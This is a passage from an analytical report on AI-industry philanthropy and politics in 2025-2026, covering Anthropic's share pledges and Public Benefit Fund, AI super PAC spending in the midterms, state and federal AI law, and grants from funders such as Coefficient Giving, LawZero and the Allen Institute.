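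The critics have the better case on the value of the old promise, though Anthropic probably has the better case on what pausing alone would achieve. The deeper problem is that Kaplan's reason is also why the founders started the company. If a safety-minded lab must stay at the frontier to do any good, almost any measure that slows it down looks self-defeating. Anthropic needs to pair this argument with a limit it would observe even if it fell behind, but it removed the clearest one it had.

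The trust did not prevent this. Anthropic's earlier policies let the board change them after consulting the trustees, who had no veto.

Anthropic does accept some losses for its principles. In the same week, it refused the US Defense Department's demand that it drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will turn down business on moral grounds, but weaker evidence that it would stop developing a model, which would be a far bigger loss than one customer.

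### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company is considering large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The fund could help workers who lose income because of AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and thought bolder measures might be necessary. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports Musk's reply on X that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public.

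The Fund's 5% is nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Their value is the number of shares times the price:

| Price | Per share | 850 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price in the listing | $83 | $70.6 billion |
| Price in TechCrunch's estimate | $95 | $80.8 billion |
| Close on 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | $102.9 billion |

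The closing price comes from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026). At that price, the Fund is worth about ten times as much as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.

These are paper values, and they change quickly. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $122.18 eight days later. The Fund gained about $41 billion over those eight days, more than 20 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The Fund also could not sell 850 million shares at once without driving the price down.

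Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the Fund may receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which the company had not yet disclosed. UA.News puts the baseline at the $83 offer price, so the first increase would come at about $124.50, less than 3% above the 3 December close. Another 2% would be about 340 million shares, worth roughly $42 billion at $124.50 each. Anthropic's board decides whether to grant each increase.

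### The pledges by founders and staff

The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The Associated Press values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which fits their disclosed holdings (80% of 1.7 billion shares at $83 each is about $113 billion). At the 3 December price, the pledge would be worth about $165 billion, and each founder would still keep almost $6 billion.

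Dagens PS points out that the founders' pledges are voluntary and that they can withdraw them. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to feel more urgency, since they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. The founders made their pledges very publicly, which gives them a reason to follow through, but they have set no binding timetable.

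Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, adding three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, charities receive 4,000, worth about $484,000 at the 3 December price. About half the staff take part. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September.

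TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's matching shares would be worth about $53 billion. It added the Fund's $80 billion to reach a total of $156 billion, which excludes the founders' pledges. Anthropic says the Fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes.

Most of this money will take time to reach charities. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. Some already have cash because in 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Staff can also give shares to a donor-advised fund, which may hold the money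 for years before passing it on.

### Who decides, and whether they can be impartial

Staff choose which charities receive their own gifts and the shares that Anthropic adds, and the founders will choose the charities for their own gifts. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the staff money will go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism.

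The Public Benefit Fund is different because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic's board will have the last word on grants unless the Fund's rules give it to someone else. This reverses the arrangement at OpenAI, where the foundation controls the company. When Anthropic announced the Fund, it promised to publish details of the Fund's governance in the following months. The Fund is not a charity, so it does not have to pay out a minimum each year, and no attorney general supervises it on behalf of the people it is supposed to help.

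*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company can still make political donations with its other money, and the ban might not stop the Fund from paying a think tank to study AI law.

The White House is already suspicious of the donors' judgement. After the announcement, Taylor Budowich, a former Trump official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Amodei was writing about a personal donation, and charities that compare health programmes have to make such judgements. But the Fund's grants could affect millions of people who have not agreed to his way of weighing lives.

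A donor whose wealth is in AI shares also has a financial reason to want AI companies to do well. The Fund loses about $850 million for each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price. If a law that delayed new models cut the price by 10% from its 3 December level, the Fund would lose over $10 billion. A grantmaker there who received a $5 million proposal for research supporting that law might sincerely find another proposal more convincing. Charities hoping for a grant might never propose such research.

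The bias could also favour strict rules. If investors expect strict safety requirements to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, the same donors would have a financial reason to support those requirements. Donors may also believe that good rules matter more than the value of their shares, but neither they nor anyone else can easily tell how much the shares have influenced them.

Selling the shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere would remove most of the conflict. But most Anthropic staff cannot sell yet, and if the Fund sold everything at once, it would lose the growth it was designed to benefit from.

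## Election spending and the fight over AI law, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop AI regulation, including state regulation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was an attempt at federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by a national law, but the bill offered no national rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

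Trump then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

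Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is probably right about the president, whose orders bind federal officials, not state legislatures. But a state may give way before a court decides. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were suing over the original. The legal pressure was not the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 over worries about its cost.

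The case for one national AI law is that companies otherwise have to follow many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages but restrict it from keeping the personal information it would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks small businesses suffer most from such conflicts. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed.

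### Was Anthropic trying to hurt its rivals?

In an October 2025 post, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public into supporting rules that it could afford to follow but start-ups could not. He also blamed it for much of the states' interest in AI law. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described his fear of the technology.

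Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard but did not want to wait for one. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to want them to fail.

The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, but it doesn't cover large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had never written one. But that expense is tiny for a company that spends billions on computing, so SB 53 would have been a poor way for Anthropic to hold back Meta or xAI.

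### How the political networks work

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025. It wants light national AI rules that override state laws. Its founders borrowed their approach from the cryptocurrency industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). In 2024, that industry spent heavily against its critics in Congress and rewarded friends in both parties.

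Leading the Future funds American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave each $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An American political advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, so voters in a Democratic primary see the name Think Big rather than the investors behind it. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy.

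In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, WYSU (2026) reported a total of just over $75 million. The higher figure probably includes pledges, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed.

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards, and its network grew around a nonprofit, Public First Action, instead of a super PAC. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Its two committees are Defending Our Values, for Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats (Texas Tribune, 2026). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million.

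Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This condition has limited effect because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's lobbying and staff, more of other donors' money can go to campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million himself. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so voters cannot tell how much of the network's spending depends on people with a stake in Anthropic.

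Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Shaunna Thomas founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates backed by AI companies, in June 2026. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost his seat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

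OpenAI has its own committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to which it pledged $10 million. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure to revive its protections, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. The two agreed on a joint version in January 2026, but other advocates objected that it would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors then put the measure on hold and sought legislation instead, using the coalition to gather support. Some child-safety groups that the coalition approached said they had not known OpenAI was funding it, and at least two left. Few people oppose protecting children, so OpenAI could gain more by helping to write the rules than by fighting them.

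### The New York primary

The two networks fought their largest battle over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in June 2026 effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted slightly less in federal records, $21.3 million for the two together.

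Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a law it disliked, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration enforcement, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of his AI law. It is also weak evidence that money wins elections, since his side spent almost twice as much as the other.

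The victory had other drawbacks. It brought more AI safety supporters into politics. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### The November results

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
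| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Known winners | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which took Public First's total from the group itself. News organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's 48 races. One was Mississippi's Senate race, where the network backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026), so the network's candidates won at most 42 races.

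Stan cites a much smaller total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats. The networks' own totals may include spending on state races and on advertisements that do not ask people to vote for or against anyone.

Leading the Future's biggest defeat in a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Republican Senator Darline Graham was running for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

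Reports of the network's spending on Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million, mainly because they count different committees. American Mission alone had spent about $1.2 million by early October, according to *Citation Needed*, Molly White's newsletter tracking the industry's money. Its total passed $2 million by the election, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News also counts a second committee, Building the Future, for a total of $4.8 million. White reported nearly $4.1 million in spending on the morning after the vote, and NDTV Profit reported slightly more. The remaining gap of about $700,000 may come from late filings, so $4.8 million is probably the best figure for the two committees.

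### Why the win rates mislead

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) attributes political committees' high success rates to their practice of giving fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. This earns the committees some goodwill and makes them look powerful.

A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance can expect 42 winners out of 48 (38.8 from the first group and 3.2 from the second), even if its money has no effect on any race. That is a win rate of 87.5%, the highest Leading the Future can still reach.

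Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and several of its candidates in close races lost. Sledge found that 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs went to contested general elections.

Primaries are a better test, because whoever wins the primary in a safe seat usually goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $27 million on them. But even there, the share of races won can overstate the donors' success. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI committees got the outcome they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. They lost more often where they spent more. Committees spend most where they expect a close race, so this doesn't mean that spending hurts.

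White's most striking figure exaggerates the AI industry's failure. In the competitive general election races called by the next morning, crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing total on the Ohio Senate race. Excluding that race, the crypto and AI groups spent more on the winning side than on the losing side.

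Public First's lower win rate does not show that it wasted its money either. It spent an average of $3.7 million per candidate, more than three times as much as its rival. Its winners include people who will work on AI law, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act.

Candidates also change their minds, or never held the views donors expected. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, wants "federal guardrails".

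### Fear of the industry and fear of voters

A super PAC can influence laws without changing any election result if legislators drop a bill for fear that the group will spend against them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety at all. Spending $8 million against Bores would be good value for the group if it made dozens of state legislators more cautious.

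This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduced. But the threat looks weaker than it did in June. Wiener and Rutinel both won, and an ambitious legislator can now expect help from Public First as well as an attack from its rival, Leading the Future. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and intends to spend in 2028.

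Many legislators now have more reason to fear how voters will react to AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

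Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI in the 2026 congressional elections, and the results do not show that AI decided who controls Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and such a large swing had many causes. If hostility to the AI industry had been the main one, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost.

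The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on the data centres themselves. Their concerns were local, such as electricity bills, water and land, and neither network shared them. The limits voters put on the industry in November applied mostly to data centres, whereas donors had spent two decades warning about systems that might escape human control.

### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's order. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

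California's law deals with the risks that AI safety donors cared about most, and Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, co-sponsored the new law. But it regulates in a way that suits the companies. Each developer writes its own plan, nobody has to approve a model before release, and the law leaves out SB 1047's annual outside audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that have to publish plans.

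New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Leading the Future spent $8 million against one of the legislators who wrote the law, after the industry had already won most of what it wanted from the governor.

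Illinois has passed laws on AI's present harms. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and must tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Another law, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering AI therapy and licensed therapists from leaving treatment decisions to AI. The employment law reflects the priorities of AI ethics researchers, who had warned about biased hiring software for years. The therapy law also protects therapists' jobs, and the state's association of social workers supported it.

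### Promises to slow down

Some of the pressure on AI companies in 2026 came from their own employees, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. The letter cannot bind a company, but its signatories have more influence than most petitioners because the labs cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's staff had already brought back a chief executive in 2023 and helped stop a $25 million political gift. Many of the signatories also own shares that could lose value if development slowed, which makes their concern more credible.

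On 12 September Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to adopt the first proposal on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

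The first step would disrupt companies least, because evaluators can reveal a danger without delaying anything. Coordination would disrupt them much more, and companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law unless the government allows it. Amodei's proposal is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge to pause, which was that stopping alone would achieve little. Under the proposal, Anthropic would not have to slow down until its rivals agreed to do so too.

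On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Safety groups had asked for outside audits for years, and SB 1047 would have made them compulsory. The accord lets the companies abandon audits without penalty and let Trump answer public concern without a law. It therefore reflects their priorities more than those of the safety groups.

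### What Congress might do

The leading bill in the House would replace some state rules with national ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group objecting that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". If a new danger appeared in the first year, states would have to wait two more to act.

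The version introduced in July, called the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the national one. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could set a three-day deadline under floor preemption but not under the July version.

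A floor would protect the safety groups' gains in the states, but it would leave companies with many of the differences between state laws that they complain about. It would also start new disputes over whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, since a state might, for example, demand faster reports but cover fewer kinds of incident. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

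Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats have 56, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. This helps companies that want no national rules. But a bill to preempt state laws would need 60 votes too. If neither side can get 60 votes, the state laws that Leading the Future wanted to override will remain in force.

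## What donors pay for now, 2025 to 2026

Coefficient Giving spends most of its AI money on preventing catastrophes. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI's company, also pays for medical research and community groups. Older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur want workers, teachers and artists to have more say in how AI develops. The table lists the sums the main programmes have announced.

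| Programme | What it puts first | Announced money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Preventing catastrophes from AI | Over $1 billion in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health, protection from AI's risks, community groups | $1 billion within a year |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations | Democracy, education, work, culture and security | $500 million over five years |
| Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies | Open data and tools that serve the public | $400 million at its launch |
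| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel | Humanity's long-term survival | $34 million in 2025 |
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory | AI that explains and predicts but does not act | About $30 million at its launch |
| Allen Institute for AI | Open models that anyone can study | $152 million over five years from a US agency and Nvidia, on top of Paul Allen's money |

Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Donors who prioritize catastrophic risks therefore still have far more to spend on AI than those who prioritize present harms.

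### Larger grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025 and about twice as much as in 2024. It is hurrying partly because the head of its AI safety work thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, probably including Anthropic's staff, and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Because groups need time to hire and plan, Coefficient thinks a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

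If those donors don't appear, many groups will have budgets that only Coefficient can sustain. When the Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some grantees had already hired staff on the strength of its promises. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions by requiring only one person to approve a typical grant besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This leaves fewer people to catch mistakes.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than the total OpenAI ever raised in donations. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution in 2026 with other researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how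 much computing it needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

Resolution wants stronger evidence of safety than testing can provide. A test shows how a system behaved in the situations the testers thought of, while a mathematical argument could cover every situation that meets certain conditions. Resolution's founders think that AI systems can now do useful theoretical work, and that researchers can check a machine's proof more reliably than they can judge a good test score, which may only reflect a flaw in the test. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and do not intend to train large models.

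MIRI's mathematics of ideal reasoners has had little direct use so far, which is a reason to doubt this plan. Resolution combines its theory with experiments on real networks, so it should notice sooner if the theory does not match the results. But a proof about a network still depends on its assumptions, and nobody knows whether useful assumptions will hold for the most capable systems. Resolution accepts that it may show why alignment is hard instead of solving it, which would be useful if developers paid attention.

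Coefficient is also looking for people to start other organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. The project offers founders $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists some gaps, including policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. It attributes these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications.

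Coefficient Giving says Project Tailwind automatically rejects proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. A team that wanted to audit hiring software for racial bias would need another funder. Coefficient is open about this limit, and a narrow programme is easier to run, but calling for an AI equivalent of aviation safety suggests a broader scope, because aviation authorities also investigate accidents that injure one person.

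### Bengio's alternative to AI agents

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its early donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Bengio thinks companies are wrong to build agents, systems that take actions to pursue goals. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

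Such a system could supervise an agent from another developer. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit. With a limit of one in 10,000, for example, the agent could send an email with an estimated one-in-a-million chance of harm but could not delete a hospital's records. The safeguard depends on accurate estimates for unfamiliar actions, which are the hardest to estimate accurately.

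The proposal also has to compete with companies, which build agents because customers will pay for software that completes tasks. A guardrail that blocks too many actions makes an agent less useful. A user could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. LawZero is still a sensible use of donors' money, because a company that profits from agents has little reason to study whether the world could do without them.

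### Health, communities and a public say

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific data that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that AI can already find patterns in biological data, so many of the remaining discoveries will depend on new observations. A single company has little reason to pay for data that its competitors can use too.

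They describe three of the grants in detail:

- OpenADMET will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, and hold contests in which AI models try to predict it. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers predicted this badly.
- CTD Commons will try to obtain the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, including letters from the US Food and Drug Administration, so that later teams can learn from the failures.
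- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets cancer cells display on their surfaces, across hundreds of tumours, to help researchers design vaccines for individual patients.

This is a good case for philanthropy, and the data will be as useful to OpenAI's rivals as to OpenAI. The grants direct AI towards a useful purpose, but they have little effect on which AI systems companies build or how safe those systems are.

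The Foundation also gave $50 million to 163 community groups in 2026, an average of about $307,000. It had set up a fund of the same size in 2025. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the groups can spend the money as they like and use any company's AI tools or none. JustFix in New York is exploring tools to help tenants understand rent records, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

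Grantees are free to choose another company's product, which counters the most obvious suspicion that the grants are a way to find customers for OpenAI. But the fund supports groups that want to explore AI, so it is more likely to increase the technology's use than to help a community refuse it. Some of the money goes to local newsrooms such as Honolulu Civil Beat. A newsroom can report fairly on OpenAI after taking a grant from the Foundation that controls the company, but readers should know about the grant.

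The OpenAI Foundation's third programme, AI Resilience, is closer to Coefficient's work. Manifund says OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs it and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board. He could matter more than any of its grants, because the board controls OpenAI's company.

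Humanity AI, a $500 million philanthropic initiative, began in October 2025. Its members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, several of which had joined the $200 million pledge that Kamala Harris announced in 2023. They want the public to take part in decisions about AI that a few companies now make. The $500 million includes both a shared fund and grants that members make separately, so some of it may be money they would have spent on similar work anyway.

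Current AI, which began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, tries to give people an alternative to the companies' products. It supports open datasets, open software and ways of holding developers to account. Its early backers included the French government and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, but also Google and Salesforce. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, a large sum for a charity but less than half a percent of the big technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 alone. Current AI can improve things that the companies neglect, such as data in less common languages, much more easily than it can match their best models.

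### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 and paid for it himself. Ai2 began almost two years before OpenAI and is still a nonprofit. Allen wanted machines that could read and reason well enough to help scientists. He did not share Yudkowsky's fear that AI would kill everyone, or Musk's fear that Google would control it. He chose Oren Etzioni to run the institute.

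Ai2 tested its progress on school science exams. In 2016 it held a contest with about 780 teams, and the winner answered only 59% of the eighth-grade questions correctly. By 2019 Ai2's own system, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York eighth-grade exam. Much of that improvement came from BERT, a language model that Google had published, so Allen's lab relied on a company's research to reach its own goal.

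The institute also built things that companies had little reason to offer, such as Semantic Scholar, a free search engine that it launched in 2015 and that now covers more than 200 million academic papers. But not all of its work stayed public. In 2020, Apple bought Xnor.ai, a start-up that grew out of the institute's research, for a reported $200 million.

In February 2018 Allen promised another $125 million over three years, partly for research on giving machines common sense. He died that October, and his estate kept funding the institute. He had left enough money and clear enough wishes for the work to continue, although a lab with a single donor is usually fragile.

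After ChatGPT, the leading companies published less about their models, and openness became Ai2's main purpose. In February 2024 it released the language model OLMo with its training data, training code and copies saved at different stages of training. Meta and other companies that call their models open usually publish only the weights, which do not show what data a model was trained on.

Researchers with access to a model's training data can find out whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. In 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, which highlights passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. Researchers studying bias can look for its source in the data, and those studying deception can examine when a behaviour first appeared during training.

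Critics of open models point out that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. This objection is serious for the most capable systems but weak for Ai2's. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter models took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train, about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Researchers can also learn less about safety from models this small, which is why Anthropic's founders built large ones.

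In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million over five years, and Nvidia $77 million including computing equipment, to support Ai2's work on open models for science. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, so it benefits from having more developers. The agency gets a model that university researchers can study without a company's permission.

Ai2 is the best evidence that a donor-funded lab did not have to become a company. It has survived for over a decade because it never tried to build the most powerful system. No leading company has copied its openness, which partly supports the OpenAI founders' view that such a lab has little influence. But Ai2 has given researchers material to study that those companies refuse to provide.

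### How the S-process divides the money

When several donors support the same causes, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with this through the S-process, short for "simulation process". For every applicant, each evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve usually slopes downwards because the first dollars pay for an applicant's most valuable work. An algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns recommending money according to their curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

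Suppose Ana has $200,000 to give and Ben has $100,000, and a lab, a think tank and a training course have applied for funding. Ana rates each dollar to the lab at 10 points until the lab has $90,000, and at 3 points after that. She rates each dollar to the think tank at 7 points for the first $150,000, and each dollar to the course at 4 points. Ben rates each dollar to the lab at 9 points until the lab has $120,000, and at 2 points after that. He rates each dollar to the course at 6 points for the first $80,000, and each dollar to the think tank at 1 point.

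In each turn Ana gives $20,000 and Ben gives $10,000, in proportion to their budgets, to whichever applicant they value most at that point:

| Turns | Ana gives | Ben gives | Lab's total | Think tank's total | Course's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $60,000 to the lab | $30,000 to the lab | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 4–6 | $60,000 to the think tank | $30,000 to the lab | $120,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
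| 7–10 | $80,000 to the think tank | $40,000 to the course | $120,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 |

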